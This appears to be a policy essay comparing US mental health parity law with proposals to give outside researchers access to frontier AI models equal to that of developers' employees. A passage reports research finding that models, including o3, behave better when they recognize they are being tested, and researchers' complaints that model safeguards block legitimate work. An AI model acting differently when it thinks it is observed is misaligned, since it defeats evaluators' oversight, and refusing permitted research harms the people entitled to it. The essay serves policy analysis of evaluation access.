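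The 2010 employer survey is more direct, since firms reported what they had changed because of the act. About 21 percent had removed limits on coverage, and only 4.9 percent had increased utilization management (the review and authorization of care). At most, then, about one in four of the firms that removed limits also added more review. After the 1996 act, by contrast, two in three newly compliant employers had tightened some part of their coverage. Large firms were more likely than small ones to report more review (8.5 percent of those with at least 1,000 employees), but half of all firms that size had removed limits. Employers may not know how much review has increased, since a contractor usually does the reviewing.

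Goplerud's team therefore also interviewed officials at seven companies that together covered more than 100 million people. Five said they had moved away from prior authorization for outpatient mental health care, except for unusual treatments such as electroconvulsive therapy. Four had switched to reviewing patients who used far more care than expected. One company might review the case of a patient who had received 20 sessions when the average was six to eight, and require authorization for more.

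Twenty visits was the median cap in GAO's survey, and a patient whose care is reviewed at around the twentieth visit may see little difference between a cap and a hostile reviewer. But reviewing care at that point was looser than the companies' earlier practice. Aon Hewitt's study of 17 companies that administered benefits for large employers found that they had been authorizing 8 to 12 counseling visits and then reviewing whether more were necessary. Some moved the review to around the twentieth visit because their medical patients faced nothing similar. One company that Goplerud's team interviewed said that treatment had become longer on average and that more patients were getting past eight sessions.

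In the interviews, companies also reported some small-scale replacement of limits. One company cut back slightly on prior authorization for hospital care and reviewed more care after treatment, when a refusal leaves someone with an unpaid bill. Another noticed that commercial plans that had begun covering out-of-network mental health care because of parity now wanted to manage it, though this review applied to coverage that was itself new. These are the companies' own accounts, given by officials responsible for compliance.

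Thalmayer, Harwood and colleagues (2018) used records, which do not depend on anyone's memory, to compare Optum's authorization rules before and after parity for 40 employers with carve-outs and 385 with carve-ins. They also used interviews that Optum's compliance staff had conducted in 2010 about 49 carve-out employers. Before parity, a carve-out patient who went into an in-network hospital without prior authorization got no coverage. After parity, 73 percent of the carve-out plans would review the stay later on request, and half charged no penalty for the delay. Authorization requirements for outpatient visits almost disappeared.

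The results were less favorable for carve-ins and for out-of-network hospital care under carve-outs. In both cases, plans changed their penalties to match those in the medical plan, as the comparability test requires, but this did not always mean fewer requirements or smaller penalties. Comparability therefore does little for mental health patients whose plans are strict about all care.

Optum is only one company, but national surveys of health plans agree with the finding on outpatient care. *Ensuring Health Plans’ Compliance With MHPAEA and the ACA*, a commentary on one of these surveys, reports that between 2009 and 2010 yearly limits almost disappeared, prior authorization declined and most provider networks grew. These changes came before plans had to meet the NQTL rules. *How Do Private Health Plans Manage Specialty Behavioral Health Treatment Entry* suggests that plans may have relaxed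 prior authorization because they expected the rules.

Researchers interviewed plan executives in 2010 and again in 2014, with response rates of 89 and 80 percent. In both years, about 5 percent of insurance products required prior authorization for outpatient mental health care. The share for visits to medical specialists was 16 percent in 2010 and 10 percent in 2014, so the requirement was less common for mental health care. In 2014, executives said they had relaxed authorization rules for mental health care since 2010 in 34 percent of products and tightened them in 2 percent. The 34 percent figure is hard to reconcile with an outpatient share that barely changed. The relaxation may have concerned other kinds of care, or the executives may have remembered the earlier rules as stricter than they were.

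Inpatient care changed much less. In 2014, 94 percent of plans still required prior authorization for psychiatric hospital care. Companies told Goplerud's team that they often required it for medical stays too, but watched psychiatric stays more closely because of how hospitals charge. A hospital typically gets a fixed sum based on the diagnosis for a medical admission and a daily rate for a psychiatric one, so it earns more by keeping the psychiatric patient longer. Companies therefore had an obvious reason to check every few days whether the patient still needed to be there, and most had done so before the act.

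All of these studies counted rules and penalties, but none measured how strictly reviewers applied the rules. A plan could refuse more requests without changing its authorization policy. The studies are therefore strong evidence against the idea that plans responded to the 2008 act by adding many new authorization requirements, but they provide little evidence about whether existing reviews became harsher once the caps were gone.

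### Evidence from smaller parity programs

Because MHPAEA applied nationwide at once, most of these studies lack a comparison group of similar plans unaffected by the law. Looking for a sudden break in a long series of data partly addresses this problem. *Was federal parity associated with changes in Out-of-network mental health care use* tracked self-insured employers' claims from 2007 to 2012. The share of people using out-of-network mental health care each month dropped by 3 percentage points when parity began, on top of a steady decline. Larger networks could explain the drop, as could plans steering patients away from out-of-network therapists.

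Earlier parity programs, which Goplerud reviews, offer better comparisons. The health program for federal employees adopted parity before MHPAEA, and its plans seldom reported narrowing their networks or adding reviews in response. Yet Goldman and colleagues found that federal employees' use of psychotherapy, medication visits and psychiatric drugs fell by more than that of similar people outside the program. Patients also paid less out of pocket, so parity may have made each visit cheaper while plans quietly allowed fewer of them. The researchers assumed that tighter management caused the drop but did not observe it, so even the best evidence that uncountable limits replaced countable ones is an inference from what patients used.

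Vermont's parity law took effect in 1998 and did not regulate how plans managed care. Afterwards, one of the state's two major health plans moved most of its members into a managed carve-out. Across the two plans, the share of members who received outpatient mental health care rose by 6 to 8 percent, but the share who received addiction treatment fell by 16 to 29 percent. Oregon's law, in force from 2007, was the only state law before MHPAEA to regulate how plans managed care. In the four Oregon plans that researchers studied, the use of management techniques stayed the same or declined after the plans removed their coverage limits, and total spending did not rise significantly.

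The contrast fits the idea that plans replace the limits a law restricts with ones it doesn't test. But the comparison covers only six plans in two states, almost a decade apart, and managed care was spreading quickly in the late 1990s regardless of parity. By 2007, plans had less reason to introduce managed care because they probably already used it.

### Why the difference matters for a new mandate

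Plans were most willing to replace a limit when a close substitute was legal, cheap and familiar. In 1996 visit caps met all three conditions, and most plans already had them. After 2008 every obvious substitute had to pass at least the comparability test, and plans seem to have added few new restrictions. But they kept many old ones, especially for hospital care, and had a fair chance of defending them under this looser test.

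Drafters of an equal-access mandate for AI models would need different safeguards for each pattern. To guard against replacement, they could record what access developers give before the law takes effect, then prohibit new conditions or at least make developers justify them. This would not address residue. If a developer's contracts already let it decide what an evaluator may test and publish, those terms would survive, and a monitor looking for changes would find none. Drafters who expect residue have to list the existing restrictions and decide whether the mandate removes each one.

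Both approaches require knowing what the terms were before the mandate. For insurance, GAO tried to reconstruct them after three years and failed for half of the employers, even though those employers should have had the old terms in their plan documents. Developers' agreements with evaluators are mostly confidential, so a regulator would have to collect them before the mandate took effect.

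## What equal access to a frontier model would mean

Regulators can compare a health plan's mental health benefits with its medical benefits. Frontier developers offer no such ready-made comparison, so anyone drafting an equal-access mandate would first have to choose whose access outsiders should match, which versions and parts of a model to include, and what outsiders may use them for.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, similarly divided model access by the group that gets it, the aspect of the model that group can reach (such as weights, training data or outputs), and the style of access, such as requesting answers, inspecting the model or fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples to change how it behaves. Purpose needs separate treatment because the same researcher may want very different access for different jobs.

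### Equal to whom

Employees are the most demanding benchmark, but they don't all have the same access. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees. All of them can chat with an unreleased model, 300 researchers can also fine-tune it, and 20 safety testers can switch off its guardrails. If a mandate borrowed the logic of parity law's numerical test and gave outsiders whatever access most employees have, outsiders would only be able to chat with the model. A reader commenting on Nardo's essay *Model access for third-parties* (2026) warned that companies may come to restrict their best models to an ever smaller circle of staff, which would make the typical employee an even weaker benchmark.

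A lower benchmark would be to treat evaluators like paying customers. This would stop a developer from refusing a critic the product it sells to everyone else. If the rule included customers with special contracts, it could also give evaluators the versions with fewer guardrails that some of those customers get. It would not give evaluators access to models that the developer has not released to any customer.

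A mandate could instead require a developer to treat all evaluators alike, which would prevent it from rewarding the friendly ones. But the developer could comply by giving every evaluator very little access. It could not cut its employees' access as easily, because they need the models for their work. Goplerud likewise found that no health plan in the sets he tested had reached parity by cutting medical benefits.

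### Access to what, and for what purpose

The word "model" can refer to the version on sale, a newer one that only employees use, or a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Access can also extend to a model's internals, including its activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer) and its logits (the raw scores it gives to each possible next piece of text).

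Deeper access can change the result of a safety test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes models that can tell when someone is testing them and behave better as a result. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model, researchers removed passages from its written reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. A tester who can only send requests and read answers cannot run this experiment and may underestimate how often the model misbehaves. Apollo Research has an interest in deeper access, but it ran the project jointly with OpenAI.

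An outsider may want to study a model or to use it for other work. Someone studying deception needs to see the model's activations, fine-tune it and work with a version without guardrails. Someone who wants the model to write software needs the most capable finished version and a generous usage limit, but not the activations. Nardo is mainly concerned with use, while a commenter on the essay considered access for study about as important.

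A developer can be generous with one version of a model and not with another. Two commenters in the same discussion recalled that around 2023 outsiders could easily get the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4, the raw model before its training as an assistant. Most had little interest in it because the finished product was so much more useful. Developers did not freely hand out the finished version without refusals. Similarly, METR has said that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails before release, but permission to test a model does not necessarily let METR's staff use it for their other research.

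### Four proposals

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, has made the broadest proposal, which would require a company to give the public access to a model through a programming interface if any employee can use it. Kokotajlo wants to prevent a company from secretly using AI to accelerate its own AI research until it is far ahead of everyone else. Public access would make such an advance visible and spread the resulting power more widely. Because the rule would apply if even one employee had access, a company could not avoid it by restricting a model to a few staff.

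The main objection to equal access is the risk of misuse. A model that helps an employee find security flaws would also help a criminal find them. Guardrails on the public version would reduce this danger, but access would then no longer be equal.

Cleo Nardo's model access parity covers a narrower group: outside safety researchers, auditors and others "trying to make the future go well", but not the general public or rival developers. Nardo expects these outsiders to be able to spend billions of dollars on AI labor, such as models running experiments or looking for flaws in safety methods. That money would achieve much less if only developers' employees could use the best models.

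Wider access would also give thieves and spies more targets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list several ways evaluators could do harm. An evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, or work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. An evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting each account and using confidentiality agreements. A commenter on Nardo's essay added that the risk need not grow much if outsiders with access are far fewer than employees, perhaps a fifth as many.

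Nardo's group is also hard to define in law. A court could decide whether someone is an employee, but not whether an organization is trying to make the future go well. Nardo accepts that access for three to five organizations might provide most of the benefit. A statute could name those organizations, but it would then exclude any newcomer until lawmakers changed the list.

Under a proposal called internal model transparency, once a company started using a model internally, it would have to offer the same model to its competitors' researchers. The aim is to slow the race to automate AI research. If a better research model helped every competitor equally, a company would have less reason to rush to build one. In the short term, however, the rule could speed up AI progress by helping companies that had fallen behind. It would also be harder to agree on a slowdown with more strong competitors.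 A company could also undermine the rule by supplying a weakened version or charging an exorbitant price.

Apollo Research proposes that external evaluators get access functionally equivalent to whatever the developer's internal evaluators used, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. This is the closest of the four to parity law, because it compares people doing the same job and makes the developer justify any difference. It also has the same weakness, since parity law lets a health plan restrict psychiatric care if it is as strict about all other care, and this rule would let a developer deny outsiders access to activations if its own testers never examined them. Expanding access even this far would take staff time and carry some risk of leaks.

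### Five sources of an access gap

Nardo lists five ways outsiders can end up with worse access than employees, starting with the one likely to matter most. The table compares them with parity law's distinction between limits that can be counted and those that cannot.

| Source of the gap | Example | Can a regulator count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | Employees use a model that the company never offers to outsiders | Yes, with a complete list of models |
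| Delay | Outsiders get the model three months after employees | Yes, in days |
| Safeguards | The model refuses a researcher's request but not an employee's | No |
| Cost and rate limits | Outsiders pay a markup or can send fewer requests per minute | Yes, in dollars and requests |
| Elicitation techniques | Employees can fine-tune the model for their tasks and outsiders cannot | Only in part |

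A model is either released or not, but which it is depends on what counts as a separate model. A developer may train dozens of versions, abandon most and merge features of others into the next product. Parity law offers little help here, because it does not treat the exclusion of an entire disorder as a treatment limitation. An equal-access mandate would have to prohibit the equivalent exclusion of entire models, or a developer could comply by offering outsiders only old ones.

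Governments, rather than developers, may be the ones holding a model back. Nardo expected governments to make releases slower and rarer, partly for security reasons, and commenters thought that even special access for researchers might now need official approval. A mandate that binds only developers would not remove that obstacle.

Delay is easy to count once the rule defines when it starts. The rule could count from the day the first employee tries the model, the day most researchers have it, or the day training ends, and these dates may be weeks apart.

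Prices and rate limits look most like copayments and visit caps. Employees pay nothing to use their company's models, so literal equality would mean free computing for outsiders, which would be expensive. Nardo asks only that developers charge no markup, and thinks philanthropists could cover the remaining cost. Even if developers charged at cost, they couldn't use the chips that serve outsiders for their own experiments or for paying customers.

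The effect of safeguards is much harder to measure. A regulator could calculate the share of requests that a model refuses, but interpreting that figure would require knowing what people asked and whether the refusals were justified. Nardo expected safeguards to contribute little to the gap, although several researchers replied that safeguards were already blocking legitimate work.

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, through fine-tuning or through the software and instructions around it. It is easy to verify that an outsider has permission to fine-tune, but harder to verify that they have tools as good as an employee's or a colleague who knows why earlier attempts failed.

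If a mandate limited only delay and price, a developer could still restrict outsiders by adding safeguards or withholding good tools, much as employers turned to visit caps after the 1996 act. Unlike visit caps, safeguards also prevent real harm, so a regulator could not assume that a new one was meant to evade the mandate.

### Measuring a gap of 1.2 times

Nardo has also proposed a single number that would cover every source of the gap. The gap is small if it is below 1.2 times, meaning that outsiders would rather work 20 percent faster with their current models than switch to the models that employees have. Nardo is open to revising this definition.

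Equal access to a frontier model would be difficult to enforce. Parity law's test for copayments uses spending that a health plan already records, but nobody routinely records how much faster a model makes someone's research. Outsiders cannot judge the value of a model they have never used, and the employees who have used it work for a company that would benefit from a low estimate.

An experiment could randomly assign researchers to the public or the internal model and compare how long they take on similar tasks. But the developer would have to give outsiders the access in dispute. Researchers could run the experiment once the internal model was public, and a regulator could use the result to impose a penalty, but could not restore the lost months. The result would also depend on the kind of work. Nardo expects policy and conceptual research to benefit less than software development, so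 a think tank and an engineering group with identical access could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

A regulator might therefore use delay as a substitute, since it is easy to measure. Nardo's forecasts suggest how far the two measures could diverge. They use a model of AI progress from the forecasting group AI Futures Project to estimate how many times faster software research would go with the best internal models and with models three months older. The last two columns below are calculated from those estimates, assuming steady exponential growth over each three-month period.

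| Date | Speed-up with the best internal model | Speed-up with a model three months older | Gap after a three-month delay | Longest delay that keeps the gap within 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | 2 times | 1.4 times | About 7 weeks |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 9.3 times | About 7 days |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 20 times | About 5.5 days |

The forecasts are very uncertain, and Nardo thinks they overstate the gap for outsiders, many of whom do other kinds of work. But whatever the exact figures, if progress accelerates, a fixed limit on delay will permit a growing gap in what people can do. A seven-week limit written for June 2028 would be far too loose eight months later. The regulator would have to keep shortening the limit, and to do that well it would need estimates of the speed-up, even though the limit was supposed to make such estimates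 unnecessary.

### The European Union's standard for evaluators

No equal-access mandate is in force in the United States or the European Union, but the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act does set a standard for evaluators' access. The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for meeting the Act's requirements. A company can sign the Code or show compliance another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which said the European Commission would begin enforcement on August 2, 2026.

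Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out what signatories must give the teams that evaluate their models:

- "adequate access" to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients (which show how small changes to the model would affect its output), logits and written reasoning, and access to the versions "with the fewest safety mitigations";
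- information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request), relevant training data and earlier test results, as appropriate for the risk and the method;
- enough time to design, run and analyze the tests;
- adequate computing power, staff and engineering support.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a requirement, but the wording would let a company argue that a particular test needs less time. It is also unclear whether "as appropriate" qualifies only the technical details or also the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also consider the security risks of deeper access, which gives them another possible reason to limit it.

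Appendix 3.4 sets terms for a company's own evaluators, and Appendix 3.5 extends them, with exceptions, to independent external evaluators. This resembles parity, but the terms require adequate access rather than equal access. A company could let its own team inspect the model's activations for six weeks and let an external team see only the model's answers for four weeks, if it considered both arrangements adequate for the tests in question. Under Apollo Research's proposal, the company would have to justify the difference.

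The Code mainly addresses the study of models. Nardo has suggested that its promise of engineering support and other resources could also entitle evaluators to use a developer's best models as assistants. That reading is a stretch, since the text mentions computing power, staff and engineering budgets but not AI labor. It may become more plausible as evaluators rely more on AI to read test results.

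A separate provision, Measure 3.5, covers models already on the market. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, signatories commit to giving an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both where available. Here, access to the version with the fewest safeguards is not qualified by "as appropriate". Signatories also may not use the results to train their models without permission, and their disclosure rules may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Access is again judged against what evaluators need, and the measure does not cover a model that only employees use.

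### Three levels of access

Much therefore depends on the word "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through "best practices", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues turned these three standards into levels of access, each including the ones before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
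|---|---|---|---|
| 1: best practice | Answers and written reasoning, the helpful-only version, earlier training versions, and the ability to turn safety filters off | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| 2: state of the art | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, and the probabilities it assigns to them | Detailed testing methods and settings | At least 20 business days |
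| 3: more innovative | All activations and gradients, and fine-tuning toward goals the evaluator defines | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The paper suggests level 1 for minor updates or low-risk models, level 2 for significant jumps in capability, and level 3 for the largest jumps or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. It describes level 2 as feasible for frontier developers today.

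The levels give a regulator something to check, since it is much easier to establish whether an evaluator had fine-tuning access than whether its access was "appropriate". But choosing a level still requires judging how risky a model is and how much it improves on the last one.

The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best. If all of these providers restrict evaluators, they can influence the standard regulators judge them by. Charnock and colleagues partly avoid this problem by drawing on other provisions of the Code, so even their lowest access level would give evaluators more than some have had. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had given external evaluators more than 20 business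 days, and of no external evaluation that had used level 3 access to a closed model.

Apollo Research argues that official guidelines should treat access to activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards as part of the state of the art, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. On this view, access that was adequate in 2025 may no longer be adequate, even if the developer has not reduced it.

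### State laws and bills in Congress

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, and gives outside researchers no right to the access that employees have.

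Both laws fit the emerging consensus, identified in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, that companies should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Disclosure could still help the drafters of a mandate by creating a record of who tested which model. The record's usefulness will depend partly on how California carries out its law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argued in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's implementation will also affect AI policy elsewhere.

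At the federal level, developers have made promises that nobody can enforce. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Anyone will be able to check whether they met that deadline, but it will be harder to find out how much the auditors can see.

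A coalition of advocacy groups had already asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. The coalition wrote in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

Congress has three main bills before it that would make outside evaluation compulsory in some form. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would do the testing:

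- **The SAFE AI Act**, a bipartisan discussion draft, would have government evaluators inside the companies test models before employees or customers used them. The models would have to meet government safety standards. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would rely on independent verification organizations and would set no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, from July 2026, would have required independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
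- **The MONITOR Act** would also rely on independent verification organizations, but no developer could release an advanced model without the government's approval.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The three current bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could still pass an equal-access mandate.

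As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills specify who tests a model and what the government can do with the results, but do not require that testers get the same access as employees. A government evaluator working inside a company might see most of what its staff see. A university laboratory or a nonprofit outside the official testing system would still need the developer's permission, even if all three bills became law.

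## Scope: what and whom a rule covers

The bills before Congress would not cover a university laboratory, and parity law has always left out some employers, plans and treatments.

Lawmakers leave some of these gaps on purpose. MHPAEA exempts small employers, which federal regulators defined in the Federal Register (2004) as those that averaged between 2 and 50 employees in the previous year. A company with 40 workers can therefore limit therapy more tightly than surgery without evading the act, but a company with 80 workers would be evading it if it split in two to claim the exemption. Congress anticipated this, so the act counts companies under common ownership as one employer. Only lawmakers can extend the act to the 40-worker company, but a regulator can often undo a relabelling if the rule lets it examine what the label describes.

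### Employers and plans outside parity law

The statute deliberately does not require plans "to provide any mental health or substance use disorder benefits", and this is the largest gap in parity law. A plan must treat mental and physical illness equally only if it covers both, so an employer that finds parity too expensive may drop mental health coverage altogether, though very few did so after 2008.

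An employer that keeps mental health coverage has less freedom to limit it. The employer-plan statute, as published on FindLaw, requires a plan that covers out-of-network medical care to cover out-of-network mental health care too. The 2013 rule applied the same principle to all six classifications of benefits. For example, a plan that covers outpatient treatment for depression and hospital care for medical conditions must also cover hospital treatment for depression.

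The Affordable Care Act later narrowed the gap for people with individual or small-employer policies. Insurers selling these policies must cover essential health benefits, including mental health care, and the departments explained in the Federal Register that insurers must follow the parity rules to meet that requirement. Some older policies are exempt. Parity therefore applies if a company with 40 workers buys a newer policy, but not if it self-insures.

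Plans can also be exempted from parity law because of its cost. Under the 1996 act, according to *Behavioral Health Benefits for Public Employees* (Borzi and Rosenbaum, 2001), a plan had to comply first and then show from measured costs that parity had raised them by at least 1 percent. Forecasts did not count, and the plan had to tell its members that it was claiming the exemption. MHPAEA set the threshold at 2 percent for the first year and 1 percent after that, and limited each exemption to one year. For a plan that spends $10 million a year, parity would have to add $200,000 in the first year. Requiring actual costs makes the exemption hard to abuse, since a plan cannot qualify with an inflated forecast.

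Congress once let state and local governments that insured their own employees exempt themselves from the parity law simply by electing to. In December 2022 it barred new opt-outs and began phasing out the existing ones.

Some states drew the boundary by diagnosis instead. Borzi and Rosenbaum examined contract documents for state employees' plans in eight states, most of them in effect around 2000. In a California plan, members with a listed severe illness, such as schizophrenia, major depression or anorexia, paid $5 a visit and had no visit limit. Members with other mental illnesses paid $20 a visit and were limited to 20 visits a year.

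Wisconsin's documents show how a plan could take advantage of what a rule left out. The state had suspended its annual dollar limits on mental health care because of the 1996 act, which did not apply to addiction treatment. But it still counted mental health spending toward the $7,000 overall annual maximum for addiction treatment. A member who had already received $7,000 worth of psychotherapy could therefore have had nothing left for alcohol treatment that year. The 1996 act did not prohibit this. MHPAEA closed the gap by covering addiction treatment as well.

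### Treatments that plans exclude

A plan may refuse to cover autism at all, because excluding a whole disorder is not a "treatment limitation". If the plan covers autism but refuses to pay for one of the main treatments, that refusal is a nonquantitative treatment limitation (NQTL), which the plan must justify. Excluding all autism care can therefore be legal even when excluding a single treatment is not. An unenforced part of the 2024 rule requires "meaningful benefits" for every mental health condition a plan covers.

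Plans cannot avoid the test by reclassifying a disorder. Under the 2013 rule, a plan's definition of a mental health condition must be consistent with generally recognized medical standards, such as the diagnostic manual that American psychiatrists use. A plan that called autism a neurological illness to exclude it from the comparison would have to reconcile that classification with the manual.

Investigators have nevertheless found many exclusions of single treatments, more than they had expected, according to the Department of Labor's *Report to Congress 2023* (2023). One plan with over 22,000 participants refused to pay for methadone for opioid addiction but covered it for medical conditions. Other plans would not pay for nutritional counselling for eating disorders. This counselling is usually compared with counselling for diabetes, and Thomson Reuters' *Mental health parity agencies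 report to Congress on continued compliance issues* describes a case in which benefits for it were limited for mental health conditions but not for diabetes. In both comparisons, the plan had already accepted the treatment was worth paying for, which made its refusal hard to defend.

The Department of Labor describes one correction involving a self-insured plan with around 1,000 participants. The plan covered autism in general but excluded applied behavior analysis (ABA), a therapy that encourages useful behaviors and discourages harmful ones, usually over many sessions. It had no explanation or comparative analysis for the exclusion. The department's Los Angeles office issued an initial finding that the plan was not complying, and said the plan would have to supply a comparative analysis for any other limit it meant to put on the therapy.

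The health plan removed the exclusion and notified its members. Its correction plan mentioned no new limits. But when investigators checked whether it was paying for ABA, they learned that it had marked the claims as "pending" while it prepared a new policy. Under that policy, reviewers would examine the therapist's notes and a treatment plan for every ABA claim. When the department asked for the comparative analysis, the health plan instead dropped the policy and processed the claims.

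Reviewing a treatment plan is a normal way to manage a long and expensive therapy, and that may have been this health plan's only aim. But it introduced the review just as it lost the exclusion, did not disclose it, and dropped it when asked for a justification. This is a clear case of replacement, with a limit on individual claims taking the place of a limit on scope. The department discovered it only by going back to check, which it could not do often because it had about one investigator for every 7,700 health plans.

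Most exclusions seem to be left over from standard terms or older practices. Many employers take their terms from an administrator's standard package. When the department contacted plans about a different exclusion, for drug testing, it found that many had not known how their administrator was handling the claims. It also thought that many plans were trying to justify practices that predated MHPAEA. A regulator can remove many of these exclusions at once by going to the administrator. One administrator dropped its ABA exclusion from about 1,000 plans covering more than a million people. The Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury's *2024 MHPAEA Report to Congress* (2025) gives a similar figure for nutritional counselling, where removing one exclusion affected 602 plans and 1.2 million participants.

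Enforcement has not eliminated exclusions. Among the limits that the Department of Labor asked plans to justify between August 2023 and July 2025, BenefitsPRO counted seven exclusions of nutritional counselling, six exclusions of applied behaviour analysis (ABA) and eight other limits on autism therapy. Plans may be moving from refusing autism therapy to restricting it, but the numbers are small and investigators choose what to examine.

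### Which models, and whose research

Equal-access rules for AI would need similar boundaries, starting with whether they cover models that a developer uses but has not released. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's records of model performance, including those of three unreleased models from August, September and November (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A rule limited to released models would have given outsiders access to Fable 5.2 but not to any of the three unreleased models.

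Testing a model before launch does not evade such a mandate, but a developer could evade it by keeping a model in-house indefinitely and selling only what the model produces, such as software or chemical designs. Lawmakers could prevent this by starting the duty when employees first use a model for work other than testing it. The duty would then cover a model that writes the company's code, but not the many experimental versions that nobody uses.

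Updates also pose a problem, because developers decide what counts as a new model. If only new models brought a fresh right of access, a company could avoid granting it by releasing a major improvement as an update. The label could also affect how much access evaluators get, since Charnock and colleagues suggest their lowest access level for minor updates. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring release reports for "substantially modified" versions as well as new models, though a company and a regulator could still disagree about what is substantial. A mandate would also need rules for old versions. Charnock and colleagues note that other researchers can repeat an evaluation only if they can still use the same model after its successor is released.

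The EU's Code of Practice has two exemptions from its requirement for independent external evaluation. The first applies to a particular risk when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model that qualifies as a safe reference. Roughly, the company must find no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, no higher scores on relevant quick tests, and no known difference that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk. This saves evaluators from repeating work on a nearly identical model. But the company makes the comparison itself, and quick tests are least informative about a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Small increases in risk could also add up if a company compares each version only with the one before it.

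The second exemption applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the missing evaluation when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organizations can test a model for, say, help with biological weapons, so some companies will need this exemption. But a company can influence how many evaluators apply through the fee, dates and contract terms it offers. Parity law's cost exemption requires a health plan to try complying and measure the result. A similar safeguard here would require the company to publish the terms it offered and list the evaluators it turned down.

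A mandate must also define which researchers it protects. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That is close to parity for the people admitted, but because the plan is voluntary, the company decides whom to admit. A law would have to set criteria for everyone, and safety researchers have no equivalent of a therapist's license. Google's safety researchers, for example, are outsiders at OpenAI. Covering them would give a competitor access, but a company might use a clause that excludes them against an independent laboratory that accepts Google's funding.

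Defining researchers by their work is no simpler, because one experiment can serve two purposes. Fine-tuning a model to find the most dangerous thing it can do may also reveal how to make it more useful. Parity law can draw on a manual of disorders written by psychiatrists rather than insurers. AI has no comparable outside authority on what counts as a "model", an "update" or "safety research", so the law could easily end up adopting a developer's own definitions.

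### A threshold that misses its target

Compute thresholds are meant to avoid such arguments by using a number. Compute here means the total count of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. A common rule of thumb for the first and usually longest stage of training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 operations.

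SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results) or other material changes. A developer therefore cannot get under the threshold by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

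The threshold can miss capable models anyway. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which cites Kaplan's post. Some of them advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Kaplan as adding that many used "considerably less", and notes that another Anthropic founder, Sam McCandlish, confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning. Anthropic's count therefore covers roughly the same operations as California's.

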